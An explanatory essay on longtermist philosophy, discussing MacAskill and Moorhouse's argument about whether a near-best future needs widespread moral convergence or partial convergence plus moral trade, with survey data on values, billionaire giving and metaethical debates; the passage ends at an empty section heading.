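# Moral convergence or partial convergence plus trade: what a near-best future requires

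## What is a near-best future, and what are the two routes to it?

A society might come close to the best future open to it in two ways. The first is moral convergence, in which most of the people who hold power come to the correct moral view and act on it. The second is partial convergence plus trade, in which only a few of them do, and those few bargain with everyone else for enough of what matters. Which route is open affects practical questions, such as whether it matters that many people, rather than one ruler, have a say in the long-run future.

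The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse posed the question in its present form in two essays for the research organisation Forethought in August 2025. *No Easy Eutopia* is about how many of the futures humanity might plausibly reach are close to the best. *Convergence and Compromise* discusses how humanity could reach one of them. They use "eutopia" to mean a future that is very good but not necessarily perfect.

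### How the scale works

A *best feasible future* is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go and has a value of 1. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has a value of 0. A *near-best future* has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

The numbers in between come from gambles. Take some future F, and compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of F is whatever p makes the two equally good:

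v(F) = p exactly when a guarantee of F is as good as (best feasible future with probability p, extinction with probability 1 − p).

So a future is worth less than 0.5 if it is worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on expected utility. They used it to represent one person's preferences, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to an impartial ranking of prospects from worse to better. It works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and that satisfy a few other consistency axioms. On some reasonable views, certain futures can't be compared, and the two essays leave those views aside.

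Whether a gamble is better is a separate question from whether anyone should take it. The notes to *No Easy Eutopia* explain that a person can think the gamble is the more valuable prospect and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

The two fixed points are less precise than they look. A reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that extinction could be violent or could follow a billion pleasant years, and that these outcomes can hardly have the same value. MacAskill agreed that he and Moorhouse should at least have written "near-term extinction". The reader also wondered whether anything important happens in the top 0.01% of futures. If, on some view, most of the value lay there, the best futures would score far above 1.

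### Why the target may be narrow

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*, which would delight most people. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and able to choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war. Science advances without endangering anyone, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own intuitions strongly favour getting this future for certain over a gamble that ends in extinction nine times out of ten and otherwise yields a best-case future. That preference implies that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best-case future is 1, but they think the intuition is wrong.

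Part of their case is historical. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid hierarchy, and often the wrong was not obvious even to its victims. Many present-day moral views hold that a catastrophe is happening now, though they disagree about whether it is 70 million abortions a year, children dying of preventable diseases, or tens of billions of farmed animals living in misery. These views cannot all be right, but if any of them is, the world has gone badly wrong without large numbers of people noticing. That makes it harder to trust that a rich and contented future would be free of such errors.

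Wealth would not remove the opportunities for error, either. A future society will have to decide how many people there should be, and whether to aim for vast numbers of modestly good lives or far fewer excellent ones. If it can make digital minds, it will have to decide whether anyone may own them. It could fill the world with machines that produce bliss, which would be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but close to worthless if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship. Often no choice is safe on every moral view. For example, people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would regret leaving the cosmos as a nature reserve, while some environmentalists would regret doing anything else with it.

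MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors (happiness, autonomy, diversity and so on), each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 whatever N is, but the expected product is 2 to the power −N, which shrinks fast as N grows. With N = 5, the mean value is about 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile scores only about 0.034. One low factor is enough to make the product low. In an example from the notes to *No Easy Eutopia*, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

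The essay uses 0.48, the 99.9th percentile, as the best feasible value in this model. The stricter definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. Under that definition, a mostly-great future needs a product above 0.32, and about six draws in a thousand exceed that.

The strength of this argument depends on the factors being independent, and nothing in the model supports that assumption. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high, even though each factor's average would be the same. Moorhouse made this general point in the comments under the summary, where the researcher Carl Shulman had raised a related difficulty. Shulman argued that if value is so fragile, then whatever anyone does to improve the future, other factors will still go wrong and the result will still be an extreme failure. He concluded that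 the worlds worth caring about are those in which better knowledge, bargaining and wealth systematically get things right. MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. Both positions leave room for the two routes, since one obvious reason many factors might go well at once is that people share a sound moral view and act on it.

### Fussy and easygoing views, linear and satiable values

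How narrow the target is depends on the moral view used to judge it. The relevant futures are those in which humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it may be. A view is *fussy* if few of those futures (say, less than 1%) are mostly great according to it, and *easygoing* if many are. Hedonistic total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, is fussy. A liberal who mainly wants people to live as they choose, and does not much mind what they choose, holds an easygoing view and would consider common-sense utopia at least mostly great.

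The condition that nobody tries harder is easy to overlook, but it matters because the chance of hitting a narrow target depends heavily on whether people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight.

A second distinction is between *linear* and *satiable* values. On linear values, twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much, without limit. The total view in population ethics is the standard example, since it holds that a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Satiable values can be fully satisfied with a limited amount of resources. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone for whom things are about as good as they can get so long as their friends and family live good lives and the future is not abjectly bad. A small part of one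 planet could be enough for that person.

Humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies. For linear values, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nothing very good happened in the other galaxies. Common-sense utopia, which MacAskill and Moorhouse picture within our solar system, would achieve even less.

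Filling all the galaxies would not be enough either, because they must also be put to nearly the right use. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the value obtained per unit of resources is fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than almost all the rest. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence for a claim about how to use galaxies. They rely more on the astronomical number of things an advanced civilisation could make. It would be surprising if most of those things were at least half as good as the best.

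A view that puts a ceiling on value is not necessarily easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is enormous, then anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. Over so small a range the curve is almost a straight line, so the view is approximately linear in practice. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, whether the view is easygoing depends heavily on how it adds up goods and bads. On one natural method, a trace of bads spoils an otherwise excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only one narrow family of easygoing views that avoids these problems, and they think it implausible on other grounds.

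These figures cannot be compared directly across moral views. Suppose someone divides their belief equally among three versions of utilitarianism that rate common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which looks mostly great. But that average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and the only basis for this assumption is the choice to score that gap from 0 to 1 on each view. MacAskill called this way of comparing views "a big mistake". On the methods that he and Moorhouse find more plausible, more is at stake on the linear view, which gives the 0.0001 rating, so the average falls.

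### The two routes

If the target is narrow, people will probably have to aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to an expedition to a small, distant island. The ship may navigate well and sail straight there, or the crew may send out smaller boats, in which case the expedition can succeed without everyone landing.

Good navigation stands for *widespread convergence*. Under reasonably good conditions, most people with power come to understand accurately what makes the future good, and they are significantly motivated to pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. "Accurate" rules out a world that agrees on the wrong thing. This standard is demanding because, if value is a product of factors, a shared view that is right about four of them and badly wrong about the fifth may still lose most of the possible value. "Motivational"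 rules out a world whose inhabitants know what would be best and do something else. "Reasonably good conditions" means that nothing blocks convergence from leading to the best futures. An early, irreversible decision could do so by closing off those futures before anyone wanted them.

These people must also be motivated to promote the good *de dicto*, which means aiming at whatever is best, whatever that turns out to be. Caring about the good *de re* means caring about some particular thing that happens to be good. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who asks to speak to the manager. If he asks because the manager is his friend, and would lose interest if someone else had the job, he means the manager *de re*. If he has a complaint for whoever is in charge, he means the manager *de dicto*, and he may try to find out who that is. Similarly, someone who fights poverty in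 order to do whatever is best would be willing to switch causes on learning that something else matters more, while someone who cares about poverty in particular might not.

Some philosophers, following Bernard Williams, find the *de dicto* motive fetishistic because they think a decent person should care about the friend in need, not about the good in the abstract. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the motive may be indispensable for reaching a near-best future, even if it is unappealing, because people who are each attached to a fixed cause would reach such a small and unfamiliar target only by coincidence.

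If the tendency to converge were strong enough, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because under the right conditions the dictator too would work out what is valuable and come to want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this.

The smaller boats stand for *partial convergence* plus trade. Here, only a fraction of people, weighted by their power, reach the correct view and are motivated to devote most of their resources to promoting the good *de dicto*. They then bargain with everyone else. The fraction can be any minority down to about one in a million, or around 8,000 people in today's population. This minimum is part of the definition, so it doesn't show that 8,000 people would be enough. Because the fraction is weighted by power, 8,000 people with no power would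 not qualify.

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example of a bargain that works. Environmentalists want to preserve natural ecosystems, and total utilitarians want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists take the Earth and the utilitarians take distant galaxies, so each group gets nearly everything it cares about without persuading the other. This is a moral trade, an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better. Such trades let a minority view have more influence than its share of supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this route is the more likely of the two.

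They consider two other routes and mostly dismiss them. People with the right values might impose them by force, but there is no reason to expect that the people with the best values would win a fight. Or people might produce the good without aiming at it, by pursuing their private interests, much as the pursuit of private wealth has made humanity richer. But people who value something only as a means tend to produce less of it. Someone who finds books useful will end up with fewer of them than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Self-interest also gives nobody a reason to create happy people who do not yet exist.

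### Where the contrast came from

The idea that a few people with the right aims might account for most of the value in the future predates the Forethought essays by at least twelve years. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) described two stories he kept hearing. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other and so create a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people share Christiano's altruistic values and use their influence to make the world rich and valuable. He noticed that many practical disagreements depended on which story a person took more seriously. Those who believed the first would work on effective governments and efficient markets, while those who believed the second would work on what future people will value and how much influence altruists will have.

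Christiano's two stories differ somewhat from the 2025 routes. His first involves bargaining and his second involves altruists, whereas in partial convergence plus trade, the altruists themselves bargain. Neither story includes widespread convergence, although he expected people's values to be fairly close after reflection. He sided firmly with the altruists, and suspected that they would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. He argued that self-interested people have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure that the new people are capable of happiness.

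He was also fairly hopeful about a world shaped by everyone's long-term interests together. If bargaining succeeded, he expected this world to be worse, by his own values, than one shaped by those values alone, perhaps by a factor of 10 and probably not by a factor of 1,000. On the later scale, a factor of 10 corresponds to a value of roughly 0.1, so his optimistic 2013 estimate falls well short of a mostly great future.

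Both Christiano's stories and the later routes depend on the distinction between agreement and compromise. If everyone held the same moral view, they would have no moral differences to bargain over. In practice the two may overlap, because learning what others want, and why, can change what a person concludes on reflection.

### Is a small fraction a small good?

One objection to using these fractions is that they make common-sense utopia sound like a failure. If it scores 0.0001, it seems barely distinguishable from extinction, even though it is described as a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people.

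Moorhouse raised the problem himself in April 2026, after *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett 2026) invited Forum readers to ask him questions. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he wrote that the framing he and MacAskill had adopted had a "missing mood". He thought it would be a mistake to see a future worth 10⁻⁵ of the best as barren and hollow, although it sounds that way. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The joy, freedom and discovery in such a future would still be real, and could dwarf all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far.

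Moorhouse's reminder about mood is a sound answer to the charge that the scale makes good futures seem trivial, but it does not make the scale easier to accept. A value of 10⁻⁵ still means that a guarantee of this wonderful world is no better than a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Anyone who finds that absurd disagrees with linear values or with the axioms behind the gambles, and the reminder does not settle that disagreement.

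Another reader in the thread accepted that the target is narrow and asked why anyone should aim for it. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account, both routes are uncertain, so the attempt will probably fail. The reader suggested that it might be wiser to make society better at moving reliably towards better futures, and to settle for a very good one. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55, and crossing the "mostly great" threshold adds nothing extra. A reliable gain of 0.1 is therefore worth as much as a one-in-ten chance of going from zero to the best future. The reader's proposal depends on whether people who are not aiming for a near-best future can reliably achieve gains of that size. On linear values, most of the improvements that come easily to mind are many orders of magnitude smaller.

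## Do present agreement, moral progress and wealth point to convergence?

Much of the hope for widespread convergence comes from observing that people with very different moralities value many of the same goods, that prevailing views on slavery and civil rights have improved, and that rising wealth leaves people with more to spare for others. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse find these observations weak evidence that most people with power will come to aim at the right thing.

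### Agreement on health, wealth and autonomy

A devout conservative and an atheist socialist both want people to be healthy, comfortable and free to run their own lives. Many of their disagreements may be about facts. Two people can disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. If better evidence settled such disputes, the remaining moral differences might be small, in which case humanity would already be close to convergence.

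Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them reveals little about people's final purposes. A hedonist, for example, thinks that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, while a preference-satisfaction theorist thinks that only getting what one wants does. Neither thinks health is good in itself, but both would want to cure a woman who has malaria, the hedonist to end the misery of the fever, and the preference theorist because she wants to be well and can't pursue her plans while she is sick. While there are diseases left to cure, the two could work together for decades and hardly notice that they disagree.

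Now suppose the hedonist and the preference theorist have technology that can shape minds directly. The hedonist's best life might be undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful wants. To the preference theorist, that life has few preferences to satisfy and could be worse than an ordinary one. The preference theorist might prefer people with demanding ambitions who achieve them, even through gruelling work. To the hedonist, that world would use a great many resources to produce only moderate pleasure. Past a certain point, each improvement on one theory takes life further from the other's ideal. If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, a future built for either theory loses most of its value on the other.

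Many people hold neither theory in its pure form. Someone who thinks a good life needs both pleasure and fulfilled ambitions would stop well short of either extreme. But people with mixed views would still have to agree on the mix, and on much else. Many have no view on some questions that would decide how good the future is, such as how many people there should be.

Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. Anyone who voices a very unusual moral view risks disapproval and finds it harder to cooperate with others, and outward conformity often turns into sincere belief. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after heavy pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Such pressure moves people towards whatever the powerful already favour, whether or not it is correct.

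People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still near each other, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even slight differences in direction leave them far apart. A note to the Forethought essay models each person's view as drifting at random across a plane. The expected distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 10,000 times as long would leave them 100 times as far apart on average.

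Both versions assume that nothing draws the walkers towards a common destination. If good arguments do this, people could wander a long way and still end up together. The analogy doesn't settle whether ideal reflection would have this effect, but it does show why closeness now is poor evidence that people will be close later.

### Moral progress and its rival explanations

The argument from moral progress relies on the direction of change rather than on present agreement. Over the last few centuries, governments have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and given women the vote. Democracy is now so respectable that most non-democracies pretend to practise it, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If these changes happened because people became wiser and better educated, further gains in both should bring more progress and move different societies towards the same moral view.

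One problem is that people today judge the trend by standards that the trend gave them. MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of glints on the water pointing straight at them. Similarly, people at the end of any long moral change will tend to see history as leading towards their own values. Abolition can still be a real improvement, but not because it was part of a trend.

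The trend may also have causes that have nothing to do with wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three:

- **Contingent history.** One wave of liberal values happened to spread. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.
- **Economic conditions.** Liberal and egalitarian societies may do better in a post-industrial economy. That advantage could vanish once AI does all the work and human labour has no economic value.
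- **Pressure to conform.** Globalisation rewards countries for sharing values, because doing so makes trade easier and war less likely.

None of these causes would reliably carry moral progress into the distant future.

How much progress there has been also depends on the moral view used to judge it. A total utilitarian could regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, more than a billion people might now be living in a rich democracy. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now kill about 200 million chickens a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even utilitarians could dispute these examples.

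Their most forceful point is that women, enslaved people and racial minorities brought about past progress by protesting, going on strike and building movements. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do that. Designers could make digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it, though the servitude might still be bad.

An optimist can reply that some campaigners have always spoken for others, as British abolitionists who had never been enslaved did. But those abolitionists could draw on the testimony of people who had escaped slavery. A mind whose makers had trained it to endorse its situation would say that all was well, so its defenders would have to contradict what it said.

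In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse considered the view of someone who wants whatever is ultimately valuable and trusts the processes guiding the future to converge on it. He thought this view was harder to defend than it first appears, though "not totally doomed".

### Are values converging across countries?

The World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981, is the usual evidence that values are moving in a common direction. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use it to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include equality and a say in decisions. As societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge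 work, they generally shift towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

Countries can move in the same direction without getting closer together. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured the distance between them in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite in a note to their Forethought essay but say they have not vetted. Jackson and Medvedev used survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that were asked in all seven waves of the survey, and calculated how widely the countries' average answers were spread in each wave.

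The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. The increase was 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first and latest survey waves, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

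Many countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, average income in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. The survey can therefore show both a general shift towards self-expression and a growing distance between countries. If Hong Kong is merely slower, the gap may eventually close. Pakistan's answers on obedience are harder to explain this way, and across Asia and Africa as a whole, support for the most divisive of these values has hardly changed.

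These results also suggest that wealth alone doesn't explain progress, since Canada and Hong Kong are both rich but their values changed by different amounts. Pressure to conform from global trade doesn't seem to explain it either, because the spread in values between countries didn't narrow during four decades of globalisation. Jackson and Medvedev found that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike, however, so pressure to conform may work mainly within regions.

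The divergence is modest, however, and it may have stopped. Most of the increase came in the first five waves. Among 33 countries with data for each of the last three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. The survey's eighth wave (2024–2026) will help show whether the pause has lasted.

Even clear convergence on the 40 questions would be only a small step towards the convergence that a near-best future requires. The questions cover topics such as divorce, faith and how to raise children. Two countries could answer them all identically and still disagree completely about the ownership of digital minds or how to use distant galaxies.

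### Why wealth might make people altruistic

Self-interested wants tend to run out. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a tenth adds very little. The wish to help others fades more slowly, because there is nearly always someone else to help. So we should expect people to spend a growing share of their money on others as they get richer, and people millions of times richer than anyone today to spend nearly all of it that way. The argument is attractive because it works even if people care only weakly about others and their values never change.

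MacAskill and Moorhouse express it with the utility function U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and f flattens as x grows. For example, let U = ln x + y/1,000,000, with both amounts in dollars. Another dollar spent on oneself adds 1/x, and another dollar for others adds one-millionth, so the person spends the first $1 million on themselves and gives away the rest. With $2 million they give away half, and with $1 billion they give away 99.9%. A person who cares only a tenth as much about others starts giving at $10 million, and with $1 billion still gives away 99%.

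This result depends on the shapes of the two curves. If concern for others flattens at the same rate as self-interest, as in U = ln x + w ln y, the person gives away the same fraction, w/(1 + w), however rich they become. Some selfish wants may not flatten at all. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Will MacAskill's summary of the essay gives the example of collecting galaxies like stamps. Two rivals may also each want a larger galactic art installation than the other has, and no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

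MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore accept only part of the argument. If people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will probably go towards the desires with the most slowly diminishing returns, but those could be selfish or ideological. A believer who wants to fill the galaxies with temples is not acting selfishly, but may never ask whether that is the best use of them. Desires whose returns never diminish also make bargaining harder, so great wealth could be a problem for the second route too.

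### What billionaires give

Today's billionaires provide a rough test of whether people give their money away once more of it would hardly add to their comfort. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A real return of 5% would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of the return.

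MacAskill and Moorhouse inferred the $50 billion from the giving of a larger group. People worth more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they assumed that billionaires did about a quarter of its giving. Newer figures lead to a similar result. Altrata's *World Ultra Wealth Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the group gave $220 billion in 2024. Imberg and Shaban's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) reports that billionaires hold 24% of the group's wealth, which implies that they gave about $53 billion. That is about 8% of a 5% return on the $13.4 trillion in billionaire wealth that the census counts for 2024. Forbes counts more wealth, with a total of $20.1 trillion for 2026 in City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*. Billionaires would have to give about $60 billion a year to give away 6%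 of a 5% return on that total.

This method can't show whether people give a larger share as they get richer, because it assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as people with $30 million. Tax records are better evidence. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matches Forbes's list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. In 2018–2020 this group gave 0.6% of its wealth to charity each year, about twice the share that the essay's figures imply for billionaires worldwide. This was 11% of the group's economic income, which includes the profits of companies its members own, whether or not those profits are paid out.

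Billionaires save most of the rest. Balkir and colleagues say that saving rates at the top approach 100%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that giving makes up 20–50% of what billionaires spend. Altrata estimates that people worth more than $30 million spent $282 billion on luxuries in 2025, not far above the $220 billion they gave to charity the year before. So the very rich direct a large part of their spending to others, and their giving is a low percentage of their income mostly because they save so much.

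The test therefore depends on where the savings end up. When unmarried members of the top 400 died, their estates reported only 39% of the wealth that Forbes had attributed to them. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, then removed 55% of the reported amount. These figures suggest that charity received at most about a fifth of the Forbes total, which is far more than a year's giving but far less than the 99% that the simple model predicts. The sample is small, since only 55 members of the top 400 died between 2010 and 2019, and some were married.

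Giving also varies widely around the average. Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate that MacKenzie Scott has given away 46% of her net worth. According to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*, America's 25 leading philanthropists had together given $275 billion by the end of 2025, only 14% of their wealth and the lowest share since 2021. The share fell because their fortunes had grown faster than their lifetime giving, which rose by $34 billion in a year.

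Giving may increase further. The 50 largest US donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 after inflation, eJewishPhilanthropy reported. The founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to increase their own giving, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving as Anthropic funnels AI fortunes*. These pledges fit the marginal-utility argument, but they are weaker evidence than completed donations.

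Even a large increase in giving would fall short of what widespread convergence requires. Michael Bloomberg, the largest US donor of 2025, supported the arts, education, public health and better city government. We can't tell from the size of his gifts whether he wants to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good, or is attached to those particular causes.

### Do patient savers inherit the future?

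Altruists might also come to control most resources without persuading anyone. Most people prefer to consume now, but someone who cares equally about people at all times has more reason to invest, because the money can help more people once it has grown. If altruists reinvest more of their returns than others do, their share of the world's wealth will grow. They might also have more children for the same reason, and pass on their values.

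This process can have a large effect, but it is slow. Suppose altruists start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest their entire 5% annual return, while everyone else consumes enough that their wealth grows at only 3% a year. The altruists would own half of all wealth after about 240 years, but less than 2% after 30 years. If people make the decisions that fix the long-run future within a few decades of developing very advanced AI, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, saving will have had little time to increase the altruists' share.

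Growth of this kind also benefits anyone who saves, whatever their goal. A person who wants to live for a million years has as much reason to invest as an altruist does, and so does a movement devoted to a mistaken ideology. The richest Americans already save nearly all their income, and the top 400's share of US household wealth rose from 0.9% in 1982 to 4.1% in 2025. Much of that growth came from rising share prices, and it gives little reason to think that the people who gained were unusually impartial. The correct moral view may even give less weight to the distant future, in which case the people who hold it would save less and their share of wealth would gradually shrink.

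## Would ideal reflection lead people to the same moral view?

Today's moral agreement comes from people who have done very little moral reflection, so it doesn't show what they would believe if they had all the facts and unlimited time, and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers have argued over this for decades, mostly because they think it bears on whether morality is objective.

*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. Realists can attribute much moral disagreement to ignorance and confusion, but some may have other causes. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls a disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Many philosophers have argued that such disagreements would show realism to be false. Whether or not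 they are right, enough fundamental disagreement would prevent widespread convergence, because better information and clearer thinking would not remove it.

### Why careful thinkers might agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and working out the means to their ends. Smith took these conditions from Bernard Williams and added that the person must not be depressed or apathetic, and must want their desires to form a coherent and justified whole. The conditions don't include any moral conclusions, because requiring kindness, for example, would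 make it trivial that fully rational people are kind.

People who try to make their desires coherent may come to want different things. Suppose a woman wants her dog not to suffer but does not mind when pigs do. A general desire that no animal should suffer would make sense of her concern for the dog and extend it to the pigs. Smith hoped that this kind of reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, which he thought was best explained by people getting closer to the truth. His argument resembles the one from moral progress, and the same rival explanations apply.

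Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why he thought everyone had to agree. Two people can each have perfectly coherent desires and still want different things because they started out differently. What is desirable would then vary from person to person, and morality would not be objective. Convergence would rule this out without adding mysterious moral properties to the natural world.

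Derek Parfit had a similar hope for different reasons. He was a realist who thought that moral truths do not depend on anyone's desires, however rational. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions agree about which acts are wrong. Kantians ask which principles everyone could will to be universal laws, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He compared them to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. He also claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He conceded that if people still disagreed deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to believe that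 people can recognise moral truths.

Even if Parfit was right about the three traditions, a near-best future requires people to agree on which outcomes are best, including how many people there should be, as well as on which acts are wrong. Parfit searched for a satisfactory theory of population ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and did not find one.

### How much agreement is enough?

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had not justified his confidence in convergence, or his claim that people have reasons for action only if their rational desires converge. Part of the difficulty is that two people may share only a general desire, such as to hear some music (thin agreement), or a specific one, such as to play a particular Rolling Stones album at full volume (thick agreement). Rational people probably all share some very thin desires, such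 as the desire to live a good life, but these would not settle any moral dispute. Thick agreement among all rational people would be very surprising. If only a few kinds of future count as near-best, reaching one requires thick agreement, since people can agree that the galaxies should be put to good use and agree on nothing else about them.

Smith argued that differences in taste need not prevent convergence, because a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. No amount of reflection will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but people with different tastes can agree about what anyone with a given taste should do. Smith prefers beer to wine, for example, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar that sells good wine.

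This reply does not work for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Sobel concluded that full convergence would require rational people to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals. But some ideals are purely personal. A man may want himself to dress fashionably even if he stops caring about fashion, without thinking that anyone else is irrational or immoral for dressing badly. For people to converge fully, full rationality would have to eliminate ideals like his.

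The distinction between tastes and ideals also applies to hopes for the long-run future. Someone who loves wilderness as a matter of taste can be content for their descendants to lose it and live happily in cities, but someone who holds it as an ideal will see that change as a loss even if every descendant is delighted.

Sobel also disagreed that arbitrary desires cannot provide reasons. A person could be fully rational without preferring chocolate, but someone who does prefer it has a reason to choose it. Sobel thought it coherent that all reasons are like this, so that a person's optional projects and commitments give reasons only to that person. On this view, people could still disagree after they finish reflecting, and each could have good reason to keep pursuing what they want.

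Smith now thinks the route he took in 1994 leads to "a dead end", and he argues instead from the nature of agency. Anyone who reflects can know that they exist, and that they are an agent able to learn about the world and satisfy desires in it. Smith believes all such agents are subject to the same moral requirements, and that these are deontological, meaning they concern duties and not only results. In other work he has suggested that ideal agents would all want to help others use their capacities as agents, and not to interfere with them. But even if this argument succeeds, the agreement is limited, because two agents who respect each other in this way could still want entirely different things done with distant galaxies.

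Critics have also attacked Smith's demand for unanimity. In *Converging on values* (1999), Donald Hubin gave several reasons to doubt that correcting everyone's beliefs and deliberation would leave them all with the same desires. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* defends an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who described a successful criminal with no concern for his victims and no obvious error in his reasoning. Even one such criminal is a problem for Smith's view. Widespread convergence would still be possible with many of them, because it requires only that most people with power agree. But it is harder to achieve than Smith's convergence in another respect, because people could all agree that theft and murder are wrong and still disagree about which future is best.

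### Evolution and starting points

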